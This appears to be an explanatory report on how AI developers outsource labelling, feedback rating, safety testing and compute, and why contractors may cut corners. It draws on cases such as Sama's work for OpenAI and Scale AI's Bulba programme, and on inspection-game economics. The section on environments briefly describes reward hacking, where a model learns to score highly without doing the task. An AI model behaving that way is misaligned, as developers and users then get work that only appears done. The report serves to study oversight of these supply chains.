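# Subcontracting and cost-driven deviations from specification in AI development

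## What AI developers buy in, and what counts as a deviation

Companies that build large AI models (developers) pay other firms and individuals (contractors) for much of what goes into them, including human judgements of the models' answers, practice tasks, safety tests and time on other firms' computers. Contractors may pass part of the work to subcontractors. A contractor or subcontractor can sometimes save money or time by delivering something other than what the developer ordered. The difference can matter for safety, because some of these purchases help to determine whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether anyone notices when it does not.

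The best-documented purchase of safety data began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. OpenAI wanted descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence labelled so that it could train a filter to recognise such text. It later built that filter into ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the order in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* from hundreds of pages of internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

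OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama assigned about three dozen people to it. Junior labellers read and labelled the passages, and more senior "quality analysts" checked the labels. By Perrigo's figures, a junior labeller earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and an analyst up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74, and said the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

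The two sides also disagree about how much time each passage got. Three workers told Perrigo they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. That works out to an average of two to four minutes per passage by the workers' count and nearly eight by Sama's. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

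Sama employed its labellers itself, but some chains have another tier. GlobalLogic supplies Google with "super raters", people such as writers and teachers who assess and rewrite the answers of Google's AI systems. It eventually hired as many as 2,000 of them, according to Business Standard, and began to use outside recruiters as well, which put a second company between Google and some raters. Direct hires had earned $28 to $32 an hour, while raters who came through the recruiters got $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

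### The components and their bearing on safety

Human labels and preference ratings directly shape a model's behaviour. A language model first learns to continue text from a large collection of documents, which does not by itself make it helpful or careful. The developer then has people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how people would judge it. Finally, the developer adjusts the main model in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the raters were in a hurry and favoured answers that merely sounded confident, the reward model will score such answers highly and the main model will learn to produce them.

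Developers train models for longer tasks, such as repairing a program or handling a complaint, in environments, which are simulated workplaces where the model practises. A grader (a program, another model or a person) scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning again makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the grader is flawed, the model can learn to get high scores without doing the task as intended, which is known as reward hacking.

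Developers also pay outsiders to test a model's safety by looking for dangerous abilities or trying to get harmful answers from it. A developer may release a model based on the results. If the tester tries fewer attacks than the developer ordered, the model can look safer than it is.

When a developer rents computing, training runs on a cloud company's machines. If the provider skips part of the computation, the finished model may lack some of the safety training that the developer paid for. Model hosting raises a similar worry after release, when another company runs the model and answers users' requests. If the host quietly substitutes a compressed copy or a cheaper model, the safety test results may not apply to what users get, because the tests were run on a different version.

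### How many firms, and how many tiers

SOMO, a Dutch nonprofit that studies multinational companies, published a map of the data-work part of this chain in March 2026. Press articles tend to quote its two headline figures together, but Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* draws them from different sources. Almost 500 companies are active in data collection and labelling, according to Crunchbase, a commercial database of firms. This figure shows the size of the market but not who supplies whom. Silva also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 intermediaries between them. That list comes from media reports, trade union statements and company publications, and Silva considers it likely to be incomplete. Amazon appears to use 18 of these firms, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters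 in the United States, though much of the work happens in poorer countries.

Thirty is probably a minimum, because Amazon, Google and Meta all refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. The Nation (2025) printed an estimate, from someone who had been working with GlobalLogic's raters, that Google alone used seven to ten contractors and up to 12,000 AI workers. Silva later found 15 contractors, which suggests that such estimates are rough, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work.

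Neither SOMO figure measures depth, meaning the number of subcontracting tiers. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens, but does not count the tiers. The widest map so far, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), does not measure depth either. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started from 36 model providers, searched the web month by month and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or some 4,500 after dropping names that appear only once or twice. Their map is far broader than SOMO's because it includes chips, cloud computing, capital and evaluation. But private deals do not appear in it, and coverage is densest around the large developers,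 so it is likely to miss a small recruiter at the far end of a labelling contract.

### Specification and deviation

A specification is the written or agreed description of what the contractor must deliver and how they must make it. A deviation is any difference between that description and the actual delivery, whatever the cause. Because the specification covers the method, a delivery deviates if the developer ordered human judgements and the contractor had a chatbot produce them, even if every label is right.

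Poor work can still meet the developer's specification. In 2023 Google had contractors rate the answers of Bard, its chatbot at the time. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some of the guidelines had raters rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and did not require "a rigorous fact check". One training example concerned doses of a blood-pressure drug. A rater who searched for a minute and approved a wrong dose would have followed the specification, and the fault would lie with Google's instructions.

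Low pay is not a deviation either, unless the specification covers pay. OpenAI said pay was Sama's responsibility. Counselling is harder to classify. OpenAI told Perrigo that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counselling and limited the workers' exposure to explicit material. The workers described counselling sessions as rare and unhelpful, while Sama said therapists were available at any time. Even if the workers are right, Sama deviated only if OpenAI's understanding was a term of the agreement.

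### Four causes that can look alike

Suppose a developer finds that five in every hundred violent passages in a delivery are labelled "harmless". Four different causes could produce identical faulty labels. The contractor may have saved money by hiring cheaper readers or dropping the second check, since a buyer who cannot see the difference pays the same price. It may have had good readers but too few days, and told them to skim. The instructions may not have covered these passages, so the labellers guessed. Or somebody may have mislabelled them on purpose so that the finished filter would let such text through. A deviation is cost-driven only if it was made to save money or time, which excludes misunderstandings, gaps in the specification and sabotage.

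Cost and time pressure are hard to separate as motives, even where the facts are fairly well known. In the GlobalLogic case, Business Standard attributes the use of outside recruiters to the pace of hiring, while Outlook Business reports workers' allegations that cheaper raters replaced experienced ones. Both could be true. Neither account establishes that Google received anything other than what it ordered, so the case suggests a possible motive but does not prove a deviation.

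Sometimes the pressure comes from the buyer. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, from October 2026, follows a communications expert who worked through a talent broker for a leading AI lab. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers went unpaid for tasks that ran over. A rater who stops reading carefully to save time is deviating, but the client's time limit is part of the reason.

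The Sama documents also show a gap in a specification. In March 2022 a labeller reached a story in which a character is raped and later seems to take part willingly. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The log contains no answer. Because the specification didn't settle the question, it would be wrong to call either choice a shortcut.

Sama and OpenAI also disagreed about the specification for a separate order of images. In February 2022 Sama delivered a trial batch of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document lists some of them under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that the original agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" after work had begun. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images and blamed "a miscommunication". A misunderstanding fits both accounts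 better than cost-cutting does, and Perrigo found nothing that points to sabotage. An outsider cannot tell which company made the mistake without seeing the instructions.

An observer needs to see both the order and the delivery to recognise a deviation, and confidentiality tends to hide both. In *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, Dias (2026) found over a year of mapping data-work platforms that they advertise projects under nicknames, often leave the client unnamed and have workers sign non-disclosure agreements. One project, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security-camera footage, for a client Dias could not identify. A worker on such a project could describe the task in detail and still not know whether it matched the client's order.

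Finding the cause takes more, and the useful evidence lies mostly inside the companies:

- Internal messages can settle the matter if they contain an instruction to skip a step and a reason for it. Often they settle less. On 17 February 2022 Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that the firm would wind down its work for OpenAI. Sama later gave the illegal image categories as its reason. Four employees said that managers had instead blamed a critical article about Sama's work for Facebook, published three days before the message. The message gives a date for the decision and leaves the motive open.
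- Pay terms show what the contractor rewarded. Sama paid commission for both speed and accuracy, which is weaker evidence of a push to hurry than a rule that withholds pay for slow work.
- Timing data can show that a labeller closed a 1,000-word passage after twenty seconds. They cannot show whether an order from above, a personal shortcut or a fault in the software lay behind it.

The developer sometimes already holds the timing data. A Kenyan worker who trained Meta's AI systems for Sama until April 2026 told Arends that the work ran on Meta's software, and that Meta's tracking system recorded productivity and bathroom breaks. In such an arrangement, the developer could check for rushed work, but the public could not.

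### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of "many hands" in computing, in which it may be impossible to hold any one person responsible for an outcome that many people contributed to. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) applied her analysis to machine learning. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argued that the hands now often belong to separate companies, each of which keeps control of the part it supplies. Each company also has an "accountability horizon", meaning that it knows the firms it deals with, perhaps the firms that those deal with, and little beyond them.

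*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the chain as a graph in which each node is a model or a dataset, and arrows run from each component to whatever it is used to make. Each node has a function that turns its inputs into the finished component. Different sets of functions can produce a final model with the same behaviour, so nobody can work backwards from the behaviour to the step that caused it. For example, a model may be too tolerant of violent text because the labels were careless, or because the labels were good but the model was trained on them too little.

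The graph also allows for "hidden interactions", links between suppliers that lie too far up the chain for the buyer to see. In data work, two contractors might hire the same subcontractor, and the developer would then mistake the contractors' matching labels for independent opinions.

Poor records make all this worse. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, describe a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the supplier blames the buyer's use of a component and the buyer blames the component. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that knowledge of risks stays with each member of the chain, most likely because of commercial confidentiality. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists gaps between organisations among nine conditions under which accountability for AI "cannot be achieved".

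That last claim seems too strong for deviations by contractors. Control may remain concentrated even when responsibility is formally divided. Cognizant, a large outsourcing company, gave up its content-moderation work for Meta in 2020, and Ahmad (2026), in *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, attributes this partly to the tight control that Meta exercised through its own software. When Sama laid off more than 1,000 people in April 2026, Meta replied that Sama was the employer and Sama pointed to its compliance with Kenyan law, but neither reply means that the facts could not be established.

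Responsibility for a deviation is also easier to assign than responsibility for most harms from AI, because a contract states what one named party owes another, whatever the law adds. Perrigo could trace the text-labelling order from OpenAI's hourly rate down to a single labeller's question, using documents that both companies already had. The soup comparison does show that there is a limit on when this tracing can happen. Before training, a developer can still check a batch of labels against the order, but afterwards it has only the model's behaviour and whatever records the contractor kept.

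## Why a contractor may gain by deviating

A contractor who takes a shortcut saves money for certain and may lose more if the buyer notices. Call the saving s, the chance that the buyer catches the shortcut p, and everything the contractor would then lose L. This loss can include the payment, any damages and future work. For a contractor who cares only about money, the shortcut is worth taking when

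s > p × L

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer orders expert ratings of medical answers at $40 each. An honest rating costs the contractor $25, mostly for the expert's time. A chatbot's rating costs $1, so using one saves the contractor $24. The developer audits 5% of the ratings, and its auditors recognise a chatbot's work 60% of the time. The chance of catching any one shortcut is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so honest work is more profitable only if L, the contractor's loss when caught, exceeds $24 / 0.03 = $800, the price of 20 ratings.

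Refusing to pay for the bad ratings is far too small a penalty to deter the contractor. A contractor who takes 100 shortcuts will almost certainly get caught at least once, but on average the developer catches three and withholds $120, while the contractor saves $2,400. The contractor can also lower p, the chance that auditors catch a shortcut. If $2 of editing per shortcut halves p, the saving falls to $22 per shortcut, and L, the contractor's loss when caught, has to exceed roughly $1,470 to make the shortcut unprofitable.

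Many people do careful work that nobody checks, so the condition describes a temptation and doesn't predict what a particular contractor will do.

### The inspection game

In the example, the developer audits a fixed 5% of ratings. Real buyers choose how much to check, and a buyer who expects honest work would rather not pay for audits. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. In its simplest form, an inspection costs the buyer c and always catches a shortcut, and catching it saves the buyer a harm of B. The table gives each side's gain or loss compared with uninspected honest work.

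| | Buyer inspects | Buyer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor keeps to the specification | contractor 0, buyer −c | contractor 0, buyer 0 |
| Contractor deviates | contractor s − L, buyer −c | contractor s, buyer −B |

If L is larger than s and B is larger than c, no box in the table is stable. A contractor who expects an inspection follows the specification, a buyer who expects compliance stops inspecting, and the contractor then deviates again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The buyer inspects with probability s/L, which makes the contractor indifferent between complying and deviating. The contractor deviates with probability c/B, which makes inspections just worth their cost. If L is $800, an inspection costs $30 and an unnoticed shortcut costs the buyer $300, the buyer inspects 3% of the ratings and the contractor deviates on 10%.

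Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, analyzed this game for police and speeding drivers and proved that, in equilibrium, a heavier penalty lowers the rate of enforcement but leaves the rate of violations unchanged. If L doubles to $1,600, the buyer inspects 1.5% of ratings instead of 3%, but the contractor still deviates on 10%, because the deviation rate is c/B, which does not depend on L. The heavier penalty may well discourage shortcuts at first, but the buyer then finds fewer of them and inspects less, and deviation rises until inspections are worth their cost again.

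The economist Gary Becker's theory of crime, in which heavier penalties reduce offending, leaves out how the police respond. Tsebelis called this mistake the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" because it reasons as if the offender were alone on an island. Rewards for good behaviour have the same problem. Reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs, which for a developer means making audits cheaper or better. The contractor deviates on 5% of ratings when an inspection costs $15, and on about 17% when it costs $30 and catches only 60% of shortcuts.

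There is reason to doubt this. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review that found no firm evidence that more severe penalties deter crime, but a lack of evidence for deterrence is only weak support for his theory. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports laboratory experiments that suggest penalties do deter crime. People reason about each other's reasoning only so far, and a heavier penalty can deter them before anyone has worked out that inspections should become less frequent.

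Contracts also differ from traffic law in that the buyer, here the developer, may collect the penalty. If the contractor owes the developer an extra $300 for each bad rating caught, a successful inspection is worth $600 to the developer instead of $300, and the rate of deviation halves. The earlier result holds only when a heavier penalty hurts the contractor without benefiting the developer.

A binding commitment to inspect has a larger effect. If the contract obliges the developer to inspect slightly more than 3% of ratings, whatever it has found so far, every shortcut loses the contractor money on average, so the contractor has no reason to take any. The inspections cost the developer about 90 cents per rating. Without the commitment, it loses an average of $30 per rating, either in inspections or in unnoticed shortcuts. Heavier penalties also become useful, because a $1,600 penalty deters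 shortcuts with half as many inspections.

The commitment has to cover the whole project. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, studies a game in which an inspector has only a few inspections to spread over many periods, and the other side can count them. An inspector who commits to a random schedule does better, and the other side obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain. With two deliveries, one inspection and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, von Stengel's formulas imply that the buyer should inspect the first delivery with probability one third. If the buyer does inspect the first, the contractor can safely cheat on the second. The buyer could solve this by hiding which delivery it checks, because a coin toss between the two would then be enough to cancel the contractor's expected gain from cheating.

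A promise to inspect at random is hard to keep, because effective audits deter deviations, so they find nothing and start to look like waste. In some models, an inspector who cannot fully commit to random inspection does not use it. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, studied repeated inspections of an agent who is supposed to stay compliant, and found that without commitment, the inspector's best equilibrium has inspections at predictable times. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, studied a model in which the two sides cannot pay each other. With full commitment, the inspector checks certain types of agent at random, but with limited commitment, its preferred equilibrium has no random inspection. Predictable inspections can still work in Wagner and Knoepfle's setting because lapses there tend to persist, as they would if a contractor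 had hired unqualified staff. They would do little to prevent chatbot-written ratings, since the contractor could simply use experts on inspection days. A developer could commit to random checks by writing the rate into the contract or by hiring an outside auditor whose pay does not depend on finding nothing.

### Paying for what the buyer can count

The way a buyer pays can add to the temptation to deviate. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers workers whose job has several parts, only some of which the buyer can measure. In one example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a home and can see whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure attention to detail. The builder is paid a fixed sum plus a bonus that rises with measured punctuality.

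Holmstrom and Milgrom made three assumptions about the job. The builder finds an hour spent on speed no harder than an hour spent on detail, the builder will work some hours without a bonus, and a job done with no attention to detail is worthless. If the bonus is zero, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are split and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for speed, however small, an hour on speed earns extra and an hour on detail does not, so the builder moves every hour to speed. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though punctuality is valuable and easy to measure. They thought this explained why home-remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality.

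The same problem arises with human ratings, because a developer can count and time them but cannot see how carefully the rater read each answer. Paying per rating therefore tends to encourage raters to work faster and read less carefully. Sama's commission rewarded accuracy as well as speed, which partly addressed the problem to the extent that its analysts could measure accuracy.

The result is this extreme because hours are perfectly interchangeable in this version of the model. More generally, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the reward for one part of a job should shrink as the competing parts become harder to measure. A flat hourly wage is a workable option for raters who take some pride in their work, but it doesn't change the incentives of the firm that employs them. If the developer pays the firm $40 a rating and the firm keeps whatever it doesn't spend, it gains from cheaper work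 however it pays its staff.

### Cuts that breach no term

Besides delivering something other than what the contract describes, contractors can save on things the contract leaves open. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) analyses this second kind of saving to decide when a government should run a service such as a prison itself and when it should hire a firm.

In their model, a contractor who puts effort e into cutting costs saves K(e) and lowers the value of the service by H(e). Both sides can observe the harm, but neither can prove it in court, and none of the cuts breaches the contract. The two sides' combined gain is largest where K′(e) − H′(e) = 1, the point at which one more dollar of effort produces one dollar of savings net of the harm. The contractor does not bear the harm, so it continues past that point until K′(e) = 1. For example, a cut that saves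 $10 is equally attractive to the contractor whether it costs the buyer $1 or $9.

Hart and colleagues assumed that the harm never grows faster than the saving. That is generous for safety work, where a cheaper reader may save 50 cents on a passage but miss an error that costs far more to fix.

These cuts are not strictly deviations, and an audit against the specification would not find them. A longer specification helps up to a point. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, and contracts could borrow from them. The standards specified the number of meals, their calories and the time between them, but were rather vague about the use of force and the quality of the guards.

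ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in Elizabeth, New Jersey, for the US immigration service, made both kinds of saving. It won the contract by underbidding a competitor, partly because it planned to pay lower wages. The contract specified what types of worker to hire, but its terms allowed ESMOR to hire people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. ESMOR also deviated from the contract by giving its guards less training than required. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service attributed many of the centre's problems to cutting corners, mainly on labour.

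The service's officials worked on the premises, which should have made p high. But ESMOR told its guards not to share information with them, and the service did not do all it could to enforce the contract. This is a single case, and Hart and colleagues had no systematic evidence on the quality of private prisons, but it shows that a low bid can be an early sign of both problems.

They favoured private suppliers for weapons, because a government can write performance requirements and check them, and in-house work where cost-cutting does a lot of damage and a contractor has little room to improve quality. By that reasoning, a developer can more safely buy a program it can run and test than a judgement it has to take on trust.

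### How honest contractors lose the market

Some contractors would rather do honest work even when a shortcut pays better, but they may not survive in a market where buyers cannot tell honest work from shortcuts. Akerlof (1970) showed why in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars, whose owners know their quality while buyers do not.

In his example, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for it. Lowering the price drives away the best of the remaining cars, and the average car is again worth less to a buyer than the price, so no car sells at any price.

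Suppose the developer values an expert's rating at $50 and a chatbot's at $5 but cannot tell them apart. If chatbots write 30% of the ratings on the market, the average rating is worth $36.50, and the developer should refuse to pay $40. Once chatbots write more than about 56%, the average is worth less than the $25 that honest work costs, so honest suppliers cannot cover their costs at any price the developer would accept. Suppliers with costs of $1 can stay. Akerlof counted the loss of honest sales, along with the harm to cheated buyers, among the costs of dishonesty.

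A contractor chooses the quality of its work with each order, whereas a car's quality is fixed before the sale. An honest firm under pressure can therefore start using chatbots itself instead of leaving the market, which could make the decline faster. However, the complete collapse in the example requires buyers who cannot judge quality at all. Even an audit that recognises 60% of chatbot ratings gives a developer some ability to tell good suppliers from bad ones.

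### Tiers and deadlines

Subcontracting makes most of this worse because each firm in the chain takes a margin, so less money reaches the person who does the work. Say the contractor keeps $10 of the $40 and a subcontractor keeps another $6, leaving $24 for an expert whose time for one rating is worth $25. The expert loses $1 on every honest rating and makes $23 by using a chatbot. The prospect of future work gives the expert no financial reason to be honest, since future honest ratings would also lose money.

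The contractor in the middle could check what it receives, but it has less reason to than the developer. Suppose the contractor would lose $800 if the developer caught it passing on a chatbot's rating. The developer catches 3% of these ratings, so passing one on costs the contractor $24 on average. If a check costs $30, the contractor is better off skipping it, even if it suspects every rating in the batch. Most of the $300 in harm falls on the developer, which has no contract with the expert and may not know that the subcontractor exists.

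Subcontracting also leaves the experts less time. If the developer allows 20 working days and each of the two firms reserves four for its own review, the experts get 12. They may need overtime or extra help to finish honestly in that time, which raises the cost of an honest rating from $25 to, say, $35.

If a single contractor bears that extra cost, its profit on honest work falls from $15 to $5, as it would if the developer cut the price by $10. But a chatbot is no slower than before, so the saving from a shortcut grows from $24 to $34, and L now has to exceed about $1,130. A price cut would have left the saving at $24, so a tight deadline gives the contractor more reason to take the shortcut than a price cut of the same size. A penalty for lateness adds the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because the developer can see the delivery date but not the care taken. The rater in bianet's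 account went unpaid when a task ran over, so the shorter time limit directly cut the rater's pay.

### Reputation, repeat business and competition

L is far larger than $800 for an established contractor that expects years of profitable orders from a buyer who can spot bad work and trace it to its source. A labelling firm whose account with a developer is worth $1 million in future profit faces an expected loss of $30,000, at a p of 0.03, if it deviates to save $24 on one rating. Akerlof pointed out that brand names let buyers retaliate by not coming back, and that guarantees and licences also help protect buyers. Hart and colleagues argued that if customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a supplier who cuts quality gets a lower price and so bears the harm. Several common features of AI contracting weaken this deterrent.

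Deviating can pay when a project is short. In a simple example, a contractor is paid $40 a rating and makes $15 on an honest rating or $39 on a chatbot's. If caught, it loses the remaining work but keeps what it has earned so far. With hundreds of ratings left, it has more than $800 to lose and does best to work honestly. On the last rating, it has nothing to lose. Working backwards from there shows that a contractor who cares only about money would switch to the chatbot for the final 32 ratings, so on a project of 30 it would never do an honest one.

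Competition can make this worse when buyers compare prices more easily than quality. If rivals push the price down to $26, an honest rating earns a dollar, and the contractor profits most by switching to the chatbot for the last 106 ratings. At $25, honest work earns nothing, and using the chatbot is more profitable from the first rating, however long the project. Reputation deters deviation only if honest work is profitable enough to be worth keeping. A developer that always takes the lowest bid removes that profit, although one that would waste expensive computing on bad material has a reason to pay more.

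Anonymity limits what a rater loses by being caught. If a banned rater can open a new account with $50 worth of effort, the ban costs the rater about $50, regardless of the contract with the labelling firm. The firm may have a valuable reputation to protect, but it then faces the inspection game with its own raters. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge sellers by a group average, the return on good quality goes mainly to the group. One careful rater among thousands barely changes a platform's average. Dias found that projects had nicknames and clients were unnamed, which makes it even harder for a good or bad record to carry over from one job to the next.

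The developer may also discover some faults, such as careless ratings, only after training a model on the work. By then the contractor has been paid and may have closed or changed its name. Holding back part of the payment can help with this problem and with short projects. A deposit of slightly more than $800, which the contractor forfeits if the developer catches a single shortcut, makes honesty more profitable even on the last rating. A firm could afford this deposit, though individual raters would struggle to.

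A deposit is no use if the developer can't trace a fault to the contractor responsible. If a developer pools ratings from five contractors without recording who supplied which, it may learn that the trained model is too tolerant of violent text but not know whose deposit to keep. All five then lose trust equally, including those that did the work properly, and the one that cheated keeps the $24 it saved on each rating.

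## Shortcuts in human labelling and feedback

A labelling project usually starts with guidelines from the developer, which describe what raters should look for and how to score it. The contractor recruits and trains raters, sets a time limit and pay rate for each task, has reviewers check some of the results, and delivers the batch. At every step, somebody can save money or time by doing less than the developer specified.

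Paid training is easy to cut because raters can teach themselves without pay, but raters who aren't paid to read a long manual have a good reason to skim it. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli describes training that workers mostly do in their own time and at their own expense. The article also cites a 2022 study of data workers in poorer countries, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid.

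American raters have similar complaints. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The survey went out through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

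A contractor can save money by not checking applicants' degrees and identities. Raters can also pass their work on to someone else. Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI, pays according to local wages, so an American or European account is worth more than a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in which account holders let people abroad do the work and split the pay with them. Reporters posing as an account holder offered 40% of the earnings, and several Kenyans were interested. One said he already worked on a Canadian account for half the pay. The account holder is in effect a contractor with a secret subcontractor, who may be competent but is not the person whose qualifications Outlier checked.

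The size of this market is unknown, and some of it is fraud. When the reporters tried to buy an account, the seller took $100 and delivered nothing. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates flagged accounts promptly.

A contractor can also save on review by hiring too few reviewers or letting them approve work unread. Finding bad work adds the cost of replacing it. If a contractor has paid $25 each for 1,000 ratings and its reviewers reject 300, replacing those ratings costs another $7,500. The contractor avoids that cost if it delivers the rejected ratings anyway and the developer doesn't notice.

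### Time limits and pay

In 2023 some of Google's raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer from one of its AI systems, according to internal documents described in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023). Six raters told Alba that their workload and the complexity of their tasks had grown over the previous year. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen, said that an automated system flagged raters who took their time. Google disputed this and said that its suppliers decided working conditions, including hours and the assignment of tasks. The three-minute limit may have been a shortcut if a supplier set it to get more ratings out of each hour, but if Google set it, hurried ratings may have been what Google specified.

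Later evidence comes mostly from workers. In the 2025 survey, more than half of those who received an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. The communications expert in bianet's account, who was not paid for tasks that ran over time, also saw the project's workforce triple. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines.

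Withholding all pay for a task that runs over its time limit is harsher than paying a fixed fee per task. For example, a rater paid $30 an hour might have ten minutes to check an answer that takes eleven to check properly. The rater earns $5 if they stop at the limit, but nothing if they finish the check. With a fixed fee of $5 per task, they would earn the same either way.

Bonuses can have a similar effect. Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier for the research collective DiPLab, heard from workers about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Somebody who worked all 24 hours would have about seven minutes per task, or less than five if they slept for eight hours. That may be enough for a simple choice between two pictures, but not for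 a long medical answer.

According to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that contributors know their pay rates before they accept a task. Contributors who know the rate are still rewarded for working quickly.

### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale supplied Google until 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion. One of Scale's programmes for Google, "Bulba Experts", was supposed to have experts in relevant fields train Google's AI systems. "Bulba" meant Bard, according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024, which Landymore summarised in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

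The documents describe contributors submitting large amounts of "spam", which covered gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, which tries to detect AI-written text. Some memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. This would have excluded honest contributors there, and spammers could have avoided it by disguising their location.

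Former workers made more serious allegations. A manager who had approved contributors' work said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that there were too few people to track down spammers. The manager said the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's group. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale caught came back through a VPN, which hides a user's location. One former contributor told Inc. that there was "no authentication at the beginning".

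Scale said the story was full of inaccuracies and that it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. This is compatible with the documents, which show that spam entered the programme but not that it reached Google. Comparing the batches Google received with Scale's records of rejected work could show whether it did.

Scale's statement was about spam, though. If Google's order required a degree, a sensible rating by someone without one was still a deviation, and a spam filter would not have removed it. The raters who submitted gibberish had an obvious financial motive, but Scale's motive is less clear. Skipping qualification checks would have saved money, but a company recruiting in a hurry might also have failed to set them up in time. ArnoldIT places much of the blame on Google for relying on Scale without supervising it closely, while cautioning against taking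 former workers' word for what happened.

### Contractors who used AI to train OpenAI's models

AI-written work was also a problem on OpenAI projects in 2026. OpenAI uses contractors to read and rate people's conversations with ChatGPT. On one project, Lily, they judge whether answers flatter the user too much or make the chatbot sound human. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors from various OpenAI projects.

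According to the documents, such projects can have more than 10,000 contractors, who must not use AI for their work. This ban also applies to contractors who review others' work. They must not use even the grammar checker Grammarly or AI translation when writing feedback.

Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which suggests the problem is common, though the contractor gave no rate. Another admitted to using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter that cited the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which recruits experts to train AI. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

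The specification is much clearer here than in the Bulba case, and one worker has admitted deviating from it. The worker said they "needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, so saving effort seems to have been at least part of the motive. Low pay may not fully explain such cases, since International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported rates above $50 an hour on some assignments.

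Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies. This person sometimes chose answers at random without paying attention, and sometimes picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The sabotage isn't a cost-driven deviation because, unlike choosing at random, it saves no time: the contractor has to read both answers to pick the worst.

### How many workers use AI

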